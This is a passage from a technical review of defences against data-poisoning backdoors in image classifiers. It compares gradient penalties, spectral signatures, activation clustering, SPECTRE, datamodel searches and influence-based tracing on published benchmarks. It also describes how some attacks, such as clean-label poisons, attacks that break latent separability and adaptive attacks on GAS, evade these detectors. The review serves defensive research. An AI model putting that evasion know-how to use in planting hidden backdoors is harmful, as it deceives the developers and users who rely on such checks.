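### The gradient penalty delays the backdoor

The next table gives results for Granziol's penalty on input gradients, with a poison fraction of 2% and random crops and flips. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
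|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty, the attack succeeded only 6.6% of the time after 90 epochs. That is not much above the roughly 3% of other images that a network with 75.2% accuracy would put in the target class through ordinary mistakes. After 450 epochs, the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time, and accuracy had risen by 3.9 percentage points (about 2% according to Granziol's text).

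At this strength, the penalty delayed the backdoor but did not prevent it. It nearly stopped the attack after 90 epochs but failed after 450. These figures do not support Granziol's conclusion that the penalty and data augmentation together produce the first known networks that are "immune to data poisoning". Granziol also reports that the attacker needs a much higher poison fraction when the penalty is used, which means that the attack can still work. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect in Granziol and Flynn's CIFAR-10 runs with few poisons. In both cases, the network may not have trained enough to learn the trigger.

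Longer training improved the trade-off only slightly. The strongest penalty with 450 epochs gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle penalty with 90. At an attack success of 82%, longer training raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. A developer who wanted an attack success below 10% would have to accept the 75.2% accuracy. Granziol and Flynn's CIFAR-10 networks reached about 89% without a penalty, though under different training settings.

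### The weight Hessian: sharper or unchanged

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether poisoning changes the weight Hessian. Granziol and Flynn found that it hardly did, in either their regressions on digits or their deep networks. Karim and colleagues found that backdoored networks settled in sharper minima. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, computed on the training samples. Early in training, this eigenvalue was similar in the clean network and in four networks with different backdoors. After about 100 epochs, it was clearly larger in all four backdoored networks than in the clean one.

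*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* reports the same result for six attacks, using clean data. The top eigenvalue was large in all six backdoored networks and low after fine-tuning removed the backdoors. Neither of the two papers reports flatter minima in poisoned networks, but they share much of their argument and wording, so each only weakly confirms the other.

Karim and colleagues offer a supporting theorem about the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which is an upper limit on curvature anywhere in the space of weights. They argue that this limit is higher for the poisoned data than for clean data. A higher limit allows a sharper minimum but does not imply one, so the theorem does not settle whether poisoning leads to sharper minima.

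Differences in the networks' accuracy could also explain the measurements. In Karim and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison, the clean network was 95.2% accurate, while the backdoored ones ranged from 88.3% to 94.1%. Uncertain predictions raise the curvature in the weights as well as in the inputs, so a network that fits its data less well can have a sharper minimum for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

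Karim and colleagues also removed backdoors by fine-tuning with a penalty on sharpness. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, attack success fell by an average of 95.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. This is strong evidence that the method works but weaker evidence that sharpness sustains the backdoor, because fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor without the penalty. On one dataset of photographs with several labels each, ordinary fine-tuning lowered attack success from 86.4% to 19.3%, and their method lowered it to 16.1%.

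It is unclear why Granziol and Flynn saw no change. They tested poison fractions of up to 30%, higher than the 10% that Karim and colleagues generally used on CIFAR-10, so too little poison is not the reason. But Granziol and Flynn used a much deeper network and a different trigger. Vigna and Bontemps also found that estimates of the top eigenvalue vary between runs. A fair comparison would use the same network, trigger and data, and repeat each experiment several times.

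### Angles between clean and backdoor gradients

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured the angle between the weight gradients from clean images and those from poisoned ones. This angle helps determine which data the Hessian could be computed on to show the backdoor, although it does not measure curvature itself. The Hessian with respect to the weights is roughly a weighted sum, over examples, of each gradient times its own transpose. If the clean gradients were at right angles to the backdoor's gradient, the Hessian over clean data would be flat in the backdoor gradient's direction.

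In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, the angle was 72° after ten epochs and 79° at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above about 70° as orthogonal. This threshold is loose, because two random directions in a network with millions of weights would be within a small fraction of a degree of 90°. At 79°, a clean example contributes about 4% as much curvature along the backdoor's gradient as along its own. The backdoor's direction is therefore flatter than the directions that clean examples affect most, but clean data still constrain it.

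After ten epochs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, while clean accuracy was 71%. Zhang and colleagues then trained a similar network for 100 more epochs on clean images alone. Accuracy rose to 91%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Clean training had hardly affected the weights the backdoor depended on, as one would expect if classification and the backdoor use largely separate directions. With the multi-label photographs, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor.

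The separation was stronger for some attacks than for others. Zhang and colleagues scored 14 attacks and tested 12 defences. The defences failed more often when the angle was smaller or the network's response to the trigger was less linear. Attacks that share more directions with the clean task should leave more of a trace in the clean-data Hessian, yet existing defences handled them less well.

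## Experiments: finding poisons as outliers among learned features

A defender with access to the suspect training set can look for poisons in the network's learned features, without computing a Hessian. A backdoor works only if its trigger changes an image's features, so the poisoned images with a given label may form a group separate from the clean ones. Several detectors search for this group, and their success depends on how far apart the two groups are.

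### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran and colleagues first train a network on the suspect data, then go through the labels, such as "bird", one at a time.

1. Run every training image labelled "bird" through the network and record its features at a late layer.
2. Subtract the average of these features from each image's list.
3. Find the direction u along which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table of centred features, and also the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
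4. Score each image by the square of its component along u.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender thinks possible.

The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so they do this for all ten labels, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images. With a limit of 500 poisons, the algorithm deletes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. The retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of clean test images correctly.

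The same procedure failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between photographs obscure the trigger. The network amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so reliably.

### How far apart the groups must be

Let f be the poisoned share of the images under one label, and let D be the distance between the average features of the clean images and those of the poisons. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues give this condition for separating the groups:

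D² ≥ 6σ²/f.

The gap between the averages adds f(1 − f)D² to the variance along the line that joins them. When the condition holds and f is small, this term is nearly 6σ² or more, while variation within the groups adds at most σ² in any direction, so the top direction u must lie close to that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their average, then implies that most clean images get low scores and most poisons get high ones.

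With 5,000 clean images and 500 poisons, f is 1/11 and the averages must be at least 8.1σ apart. With 125 poisons, they must be at least 15.7σ apart. The result still allows a share f of each group to fall on the wrong side of the threshold, which could mean about 450 clean images when there are 500 poisons. The method also needs the poisons to be a minority, because if they made up half the class, both groups would be equally far from the overall average and the scores would not separate them.

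The published measurements fall well short of this condition. In one experiment, adding 500 poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class moved the average features by 6.2, which puts the clean and poisoned averages about 68 apart. The reported singular values imply that the clean features had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction. D² was therefore about 16σ², while the condition requires 66σ². The method still removed all but seven of the poisons. The condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for clean images that vary as much along the line between the averages as in any other direction.

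These figures may also explain why fewer poisons are harder to find. With 500 poisons, the gap adds about 380 to the variance along the line between the averages, while the clean images have a variance of 285 in their most variable direction. With 250 poisons at the same distance, the gap would add only about 210, so the direction u would depend much more on ordinary differences between birds. When Tran and colleagues ran this attack with 250 poisons, 57 remained after the deletion.

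That was their worst result. Across the eight attacks in their main results, at most seven of 500 poisons survived, and in half of the runs with 250 poisons none did. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a cleanly trained network, and even the 57 surviving poisons were not enough to sustain a backdoor.

Tran and colleagues also tried to hide the poisons by making the clean class more varied. They merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed every poison in all eight runs.

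### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for two clusters instead of one stretched direction. The method compresses the features from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example, then divides each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. The method made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature.

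K-means also splits a clean class into two clusters, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. One compares the clusters' sizes, and another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The third retrains the network without one cluster and checks how the new network labels the images left out. It usually assigns poisoned images to the class they came from.

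The retraining test was right every time, but the two tests that take less computation were not. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29% to 71%, almost the same as the 30% to 70% split in two clean digit classes. Its silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poison. But the retraining test depends on poisons having wrong labels. A network retrained without a cluster of clean-label poisons would probably give most of them the label they already have.

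Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because a poisoned image still resembles its original class, which the network has learned to distinguish from the target class. Training did not require the network to learn differences within a class. This would also explain why merging cats and dogs did not hide the poisoned cars.

By the same reasoning, clustering should do worse when the original and target classes have similar features. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) tested clustering on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Depending on the pair, it found between 25% and 97% of the poisons when the trigger was a single pixel, and between 6% and 96% when the trigger was a faint picture laid over the whole image. In the worst case, it also put half of the clean images in the poisoned cluster, as many as a random split would.

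*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise reports that a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean features poorly separated. Yet in their one-pixel attacks with 500 poisons, Tran and colleagues removed nearly all of them. Two groups can overlap too much for k-means to separate them and still differ enough along one direction for a scoring method to work.

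### Rescaling the features first

A later method, SPECTRE, handles cases where clean images vary so much in other directions that u misses the poisons. It whitens the features, rescaling them so that the clean images have the same variance in every direction.

Suppose the clean features have variance 25 in one direction and 1 in all others, and 5% of the class are poisons lying 8 units away along one of the variance-1 directions. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 64, or about 3, to the variance in that direction, bringing it to about 4. The top direction is still the one with variance 25, and ranking images by their scores along it would pick out unusual clean images. After whitening with the clean covariance, the variance is about 4 in the poisons' direction and 1 in every other direction.

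The defender doesn't know the clean covariance, and, as in linear regression, rescaling with the covariance of the poisoned data would hide the poisons again. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimate, which stays close to the clean covariance even if a small share of the points are poisons. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical example in which filtering reduces the share of poisons only if the data are first whitened with a robust estimate rather than an ordinary one.

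A robust estimate needs many more images than features. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, and the network's layer had 4,096 features, so SPECTRE first keeps only the directions with the most variance. It may discard the poisons' direction if it keeps too few, but the estimate becomes unreliable if it keeps too many.

In SPECTRE's original evaluation, the attacker used a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisons, spectral signatures cut attack success from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250 poisons they barely changed it, and with 125 they raised it from 62.7% to 83.4%, because they deleted clean images from the target class and left the poisons in. SPECTRE cut attack success to 0.1% or less in all three cases. It also removed every poison in nine tests with clean-label attacks.

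### Input gradients instead of features

Chan and Ong look for the trigger in a different quantity. For each training image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They expect the gradients of poisoned images to share a pattern μ at the trigger's position, because the network gives large weights to the trigger. Clean images do not activate those weights, so their gradients should contain only noise. If the noise has variance η in every direction, the matrix of average products between gradient entries is

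fμμᵀ + ηI.

Its top eigenvector is proportional to μ. Chan and Ong then measure each gradient's component along this eigenvector and split the values into two clusters. In their experiments, the eigenvectors resembled the triggers when displayed as images.

Their theorem shows that any positive share of poisons is enough with unlimited data. With about 5,500 images of 3,072 pixel values each, however, the poisons would have to add about 75% to the noise variance along μ to reach the random-matrix threshold for an outlier.

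The method also identifies the target class, which is the one whose two clusters differ most. To find the class the poisons came from, Chan and Ong recompute the gradients with each possible label in the loss and choose the label that gives the strongest signal. Clean-label poisons have no separate class of origin, so this step would not apply to them.

In 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisons, the method found between 84% and 100% of the poisons and wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of the clean images in the target class. Chan and Ong then relabelled the detected poisons, added the recovered pattern to images from other classes and retrained the network. For one-pixel triggers, this reduced attack success to at most 6.1%. That was about as effective as spectral signatures, which reduced it to at most 7.2%, but Chan and Ong's method did not need the number of poisons in advance.

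### Planted triggers and natural features

All these detectors assume that a poisoned group looks different from anything in ordinary data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every detector must make some assumption of this kind. They pasted hats onto some cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A network trained on the altered dataset tended to label other images "cat" when they had a hat added.

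A collection of photographs that no attacker has touched might also contain many cats in hats. If the two training sets were identical, a detector that examined only the data would have to give the same answer for both, even though an attacker made only one of them.

Some triggers work even on models trained without poisoned data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering could not reliably distinguish sets of images containing such natural triggers from sets of clean images.

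The argument rules out a detector that works on every possible dataset, but not one that works against particular attacks. A defender usually knows something about the data, for example that the same grey pixel rarely appears in the same place in 500 unpoisoned photographs.

One such assumption, often called latent separability, is that poisoned and clean points form separate groups in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) that this holds for a wide range of known attacks. They also built working attacks that violate the assumption, and detectors that relied on it performed poorly against them. Finding no separate group is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

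### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption based on what a backdoor does. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". (This differs from the learned features above, which are numbers inside the network.) Let g(k) be the model's average output in favour of the given label, measured on held-out images with the property, when exactly k training images have it. The *strength* of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

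s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of training images. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead.

A successful backdoor must have a high strength at some k, because g is low without poisons and high with all of them. But its strength may be low at the k the defender tests. In the earlier example of identical poisons, masking lowers the strength from 0.5 with no poisons to 0.002 with 20.

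Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured strength by training networks on random halves of the data. In one attack with 5% poisons, half of the poisons were enough to saturate the backdoor, so its measured strength was close to zero. Ranking the images by their estimated response to the trigger put a random poison above a random clean image only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead raised this to 99.3%. A defender who doesn't know the number of poisons would have to try several subset sizes.

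### Searching for examples that support one another

The detector uses *datamodels* to find the strongest feature without knowing what it is. A datamodel predicts a network's output on an image from the list of examples the network was trained on. Each training example has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the examples in that list. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these weights by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10.

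The weights form a table with a row and a column for every training image. Poisons help the network give other poisons the attacker's label, so the weights between poisons should be large. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that the remaining images have on them. The detector therefore looks for the group of images for which this difference is largest.

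Checking every group is impossible, so the detector starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the difference. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives higher scores to images that often end up in the final groups. The defender deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrains. Because the search works on whole groups, masking is less of a problem than when a defender scores each poison separately, provided the groups are small enough.

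The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the retrained network classified correctly. The comparison includes a 2021 method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisons does not improve accuracy on clean data. The last two attacks use clean-label poisons but omit the adversarial changes that would make the images harder to recognise.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Jin's method | Strongest feature |
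|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20 | 20 | 31 | 20 | 86 | 85 |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 13 | 13 | 14 | – | 86 | 83 |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50 | 49 | 78 | 45 | 86 | 84 |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 11 | 11 | 13 | – | 85 | 84 |
| 5. Clean-label, 1.5% | 76 | 83 | 85 | 81 | 86 | 84 |
| 6. Clean-label, 5% | 42 | 51 | 86 | 51 | 86 | 85 |
| 7. Clean-label, unaltered, 5% | 72 | 73 | 83 | 77 | 82 | 84 |
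| 8. Clean-label, unaltered, 10% | 52 | 57 | 72 | 52 | 71 | 85 |

Only the strongest-feature detector worked in all eight experiments. But Jin's method did slightly better in the first six and kept clean accuracy higher in all eight. The strongest-feature detector lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because it deleted many clean images. Training 100,000 networks would also be impractical for a large model.

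Spectral signatures did better than SPECTRE in all six of these experiments that included both. In SPECTRE's original evaluation, by contrast, SPECTRE removed every backdoor and spectral signatures often failed. The two evaluations used different networks and attacks, and Khaddaj and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. How a detector ranks in one set of tests is evidently a poor guide to how it will rank in another.

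### Following the loss during training

More recent detectors record how the loss on each example changes during training, instead of examining the finished network's features. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes Telltale, a method based on the assumption that the network learns the ordinary task and the backdoor as separate tasks, and that the losses on their examples fluctuate differently.

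The loss curves of poisoned and clean examples overlap so much that Gao and colleagues could not separate them directly. They keep only the part of each curve after the network has converged, where the relative difference between the two groups is larger, and break it down into slow and fast fluctuations. "Spectrum" in their title refers to these frequencies, not to eigenvalues. They then cluster the examples with an algorithm that can leave a clean dataset as a single cluster and treat poisons as outliers. The defender doesn't need trusted examples or an estimate of the number of poisons.

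Gao and colleagues report that Telltale found at least 95.52% of the poisons in every test and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean examples. The tests covered images, audio, text and a regression task, and included clean-label poisons and backdoors that the trigger activates only on inputs from one class. Because poisons are rare, even a 0.61% false alarm rate can mean that many of the flagged examples are clean. At these rates, in a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisons, about 300 of the roughly 780 flagged images would be clean.

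BaDLoss, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, also tracks the loss on each example, but compares it with the losses on a small set of examples known to be clean. It assumes that the network learns poisons at an unusual pace and that these clean examples are typical of the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues' objection applies to both methods, because a network may also learn a rare feature of clean data as if it were a separate task.

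## Experiments: tracing poisons by influence in image classifiers

If a backdoor caused a wrong prediction, the poisons should be among the training images that most influenced it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, using about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20 of which were poisons with a small coloured square. They computed each training image's influence on the average loss of 20 test queries. Only 2 of the 20 poisons were among the 190 most influential images. This is better than chance, but deleting all 190 images would still leave 18 poisons in the training set.

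A poor approximation could explain this result, so Lin and colleagues also measured leave-one-out effects directly. They trained 39 networks, each without one of these images: the ten with the highest influence, the ten with the lowest, and the poisons in neither group. Many poisons had effects almost as small as those of clean images, as expected from masking, so a more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not have found these poisons.

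A similar attack with 50 poisons shows that the missing effect occurs when the training set is smaller. Networks trained on random subsets of the data still gave the attacker's label with up to half of the training images removed. Their score for that label rose from near zero to near one as the subset grew from roughly 10% to 50% of the data. Beyond that point, adding one more poison made almost no difference.

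### Averaging over random subsets

Lin and colleagues therefore measure a point's effect on subsets of many sizes, including those too small for the backdoor to be complete. Let U(S) be the score that a network trained on subset S gives the attacker's label on the chosen test image. The *average marginal effect* of training point i is the average of

U(S with i) − U(S without i)

over random subsets S. To draw a subset, they first choose a probability p, for example 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and then include each point with that probability.

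This weakens masking because a small subset contains few other poisons. In the worked example with 20 identical poisons, adding one poison to the other 19 raises the response to the trigger by 0.0024. If each of the other 19 is present with probability p = 0.2, the average rise is 0.056. Averaging over the four values of p gives 0.020, more than eight times the leave-one-out effect. If p is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the measure becomes the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. Each poison then gets an equal share of the full response, or 0.048.

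Lin and colleagues train one collection of networks on random subsets and fit a regression to their scores, as for a datamodel, because training separate networks for every point would be far too slow. The regression is a LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that only a few training images matter to the prediction. To choose a cut-off, they give every image a fake counterpart that plays no part in training, and select the images whose coefficients clearly exceed those of the fakes.

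With 20 poisons and about 2,500 networks, the method's *precision* (the share of selected images that were poisons) was 95.3%, and its *recall* (the share of poisons it found) was 58.8%. With 50 poisons and about 12,500 networks, precision was 96.9% and recall was 54.4%. At the reported 108.5 seconds per network, training the 12,500 networks one after another would take nearly 16 days, though they can be reused to investigate other suspicious predictions.

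Starting each network from the fully trained one cut the time to 7.9 seconds. With 50% more networks, recall for the 50 poisons rose to 87.1%. With only 20 poisons, this shortcut found almost none of them until the number of networks reached about 15,000.

The method can also distinguish between attacks. Lin and colleagues planted three triggers in different positions, each with 20 poisons. When the method traced a wrong prediction, on average at least 96% of the images it selected came from the attack that caused the error. SCAn, a detector based on learned features, put nearly all the poisons in one group, together with many clean images.

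All of these tests start from a known bad prediction and check the selected images against the known poisons. The reported CIFAR-10 test of deleting images and retraining the model used ordinary predictions, and the label often stayed the same although confidence fell. A recall of 58.8% would leave about eight of the 20 poisons in the data, and we can't tell from the precision and recall figures whether eight are enough to sustain the backdoor.

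### Regularisation and model complexity

Cinà and colleagues trace the same rise by changing the poisons' weight instead of their number. They multiply the poisons' training loss by a factor that goes from 0 to 1 and plot the loss on triggered test inputs against this factor. The summed influence described earlier is the slope of this curve at 0.

In a small two-dimensional example, a strongly regularised support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between classes, learned the backdoor only when the poisons had nearly their full weight. With one-tenth of that regularisation strength, it learned the backdoor at a low weight. The finding that more complex models learn backdoors faster comes from linear and kernel classifiers trained on pairs of image classes with varying regularisation, and from ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, each trained for 10 or 50 epochs.

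However, regularisation reduces masking in the finished model. In the worked example, raising the penalty ρ from 1 to 20 lowers the initial slope from 20 to 1 but raises each poison's final influence from 0.0023 to 0.0125. A flexible model therefore learns the backdoor easily, and each poison then has a low influence score.

### Rankings that change between training runs

An influence ranking may also depend on chance. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They used one dataset of 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones and another of about 800 handwritten letters. Influence scores from the two networks in a pair had a correlation of 0.02 on the digits and zero on the letters. Scores from leave-one-out retraining were barely more consistent, with correlations of 0.04 and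 0.01. The results from Lin and colleagues' 39 networks should therefore be read with caution, because random differences between runs can be larger than the effect of one image.

TracIn was much more stable. For each copy of the network saved during training, it takes the dot product of the training and test images' gradients and multiplies it by the learning rate, then sums the results over the copies. The correlation between runs was 0.78 on the digits and 0.79 on the letters, and averaging the scores over 20 networks raised both to 0.94. Averaging didn't help influence functions, whose correlations stayed near zero.

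TracIn is also less affected by masking because it covers the part of training before the model has learned the backdoor. In the worked example, the 20 poisons raise the response equally during training, so TracIn assigns each roughly a twentieth of the rise.

K and Søgaard then used poisons to compare the estimators. They added a trigger to 100 of the handwritten zeros and relabelled them as ones. For 100 triggered test images, they compared the average influence of the poisons with that of the clean images in each class, again averaging over 20 networks. Every estimator gave the poisons the highest average on the digits, but only two versions of TracIn and the cosine similarity between gradients did so on the letters.

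A ranking can be stable without being correct. Representer points, a method that compares images by their last-layer features, had correlations of 0.995 on the digits and 0.94 on the letters after averaging, yet it failed to identify the poisons among the letters. The test is also easy to pass, since a few very influential poisons can raise the group's average while others rank low. The test starts from known triggered images, and K and Søgaard did not delete the highest-ranked points and retrain.

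### Correcting for small gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, built a case in which the poisons should have been easy to trace. They trained networks on 10,000 photographs to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, whereas networks trained without them classified new zeros almost at random, so the 150 images were clearly responsible for the "aeroplane" answer.

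Influence functions ranked frogs as the most influential images. TracIn did better, but no standard estimator consistently put the handwritten zeros in the top five. The networks fitted the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. The zeros therefore had small gradients and small influence scores too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this effect a low-loss penalty.

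Their correction divides each gradient by its length before computing the score. In the worked example, each of the 20 poisons had an influence of 0.0023, while a clean image with a larger residual had 0.005. After the correction, each poison scored 0.048 and the clean image 0.01, so the poisons ranked first. The corrected score puts more weight on whether two images depend on the same parameters, much like the normalised Bayesian influence of Kreer and colleagues, and it no longer estimates how much deleting an image would change the prediction.

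The most successful version, *gradient aggregated similarity* (GAS), applies the correction to TracIn. At each saved copy of the network, it measures the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients. In the test with handwritten zeros, the correction improved the estimators' area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well they rank poisons first, by up to 25 times. Another variant normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one network, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so the other layers would otherwise have had little effect on the result.

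### Finding the attacked input

GAS can also help a defender who has a set of test inputs to check but no known bad prediction. The training images' influence scores are roughly normally distributed for an ordinary input, but for an attacked input, the poisons' scores form a separate group at the upper end.

Hammoudeh and Lowd look for this upper tail in four steps.

1. Compute the GAS score of every training image for each test input.
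2. Subtract the median score for that input and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort much.
3. Take one of the largest results, such as the tenth largest, as the input's suspicion score.
4. Start with the most suspicious input, delete the training images that influence it unusually strongly, and retrain. Repeat until the prediction changes.

The attacked input must be in the collection, so the method can detect a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. The method also assumes that there are enough poisons to form a tail but few enough that they remain outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect it to fail if there are fewer poisons than the position chosen in step 3, or if poisons make up about 10% of the data.

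The experiments used two-class CIFAR-10 problems with 150 poisons among 10,000 training images. The triggers were one or four altered pixels, or faint noise over the whole image. The test for attacked inputs was nearly perfect. Starting from one randomly chosen triggered image, the deletion step removed about 131 poisons (87.6%) and 49 clean images (0.5%). The model then classified the chosen image correctly in every case, but this was guaranteed because the procedure continues until the prediction changes.

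Attack success on triggered images the defender had not examined is a better test. Retraining lowered it from 90.5% to 11.9%, or to 6.7% with layer-by-layer normalisation. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The rankings were therefore good enough to remove most of the backdoor.

A second test placed 50 clean-label poisons among 25,000 images to change the prediction for one unaltered photograph. The method usually ranked that photograph as the most suspicious. Deletion removed 65.1% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean images, which corrected the prediction without reducing accuracy. When Hammoudeh and Lowd had the attacker also try to keep the GAS scores low, the method's performance fell by only 7% at finding poisons and 9% at finding attacked photographs. This result covers one adaptive attack and does not guarantee that the method would withstand others.

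### Comparing influence before and after a change

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start with a single affected test image. They first compute every training image's influence on the attacker's label, using the EK-FAC approximation to the inverse Hessian. They then give the test image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it before computing the influences again. They repeat this with several different changes and flag the training images whose influence falls sharply nearly every time. They assume that the changes break the link between the test image and the poisons but affect the influence of clean images less consistently.

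The derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to the network's output scores is the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 in the position of the given label. Subtracting the lists for two labels cancels the probabilities, so if the image stays the same and only its label changes, the change in influence measures a training image's effect on the gap between the attacker's score and the random label's score. With only two classes, taking this difference would leave the ranking unchanged. With more classes, a training image has to favour the attacker's label over several alternatives.

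Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared their method with the original EK-FAC influence scores on three attacks. Two of the attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images and added either a faint pattern across the whole image or a patch in one corner. The third, Witches' Brew, is a clean-label attack on one chosen test image.

| Dataset and attack | Poisons | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
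|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |

Deleting the images flagged by Δ-Influence and retraining brought attack success below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC and activation clustering each did so in three. The EK-FAC results also show that the failure reported by Lin and colleagues can occur with newer estimators. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC had to flag about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, to find every poison.

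Δ-Influence still flags far more clean images than poisons. Its precision in the CIFAR-10 patch attack is 17.6%, so a defender would delete about 2,300 clean images along with about 500 poisons. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data to balance detection against false alarms. Measuring that balance seems to require some known poisons, which a defender may not have.

Changing only the label revealed nearly as many poisons in this attack, but precision fell to 4.0%. Changing only the image gave a precision of 14.4% but missed almost a third of the poisons. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using five affected images instead of one raised precision for a patch attack from 49.0% to 66.7%, while recall stayed at 100%. Using ten raised precision only to 67.2%. Li and colleagues note that other recent methods, including those of Coalson and colleagues (2025) and Min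 and colleagues (2025), typically assume that the defender has identified more affected inputs.

Deleting only 19.4% of the CIFAR-10 poisons stopped the Witches' Brew attack. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that the 19.4% they had found caused nearly all of the effect.

But the first deletion's precision of 3.3% implies that it also removed about 2,800 clean images, while the second removed only poisons. Some of those clean images may have supported the wrong prediction. Deleting only the detected poisons in one run, and only the wrongly flagged clean images in another, would separate the two explanations.

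### Searching for a group without a bad prediction

A defender who has no affected input can use the training images as queries. In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) assume that poisons influence one another more strongly than clean examples do. They estimate how removing each training image would change the prediction for every other one, then average the two estimates for each pair. These averages are the link strengths in a network of images called an influence graph.

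The defender then looks for the group of a given size with the strongest average link. An exact search is impractical, so Sun and colleagues either start with the most strongly linked pair and add images one at a time, or repeatedly merge small groups. The defender has to supply the number of poisons or tune it. As in spectral signatures, the defender deletes 1.5 times that many images and retrains the model.

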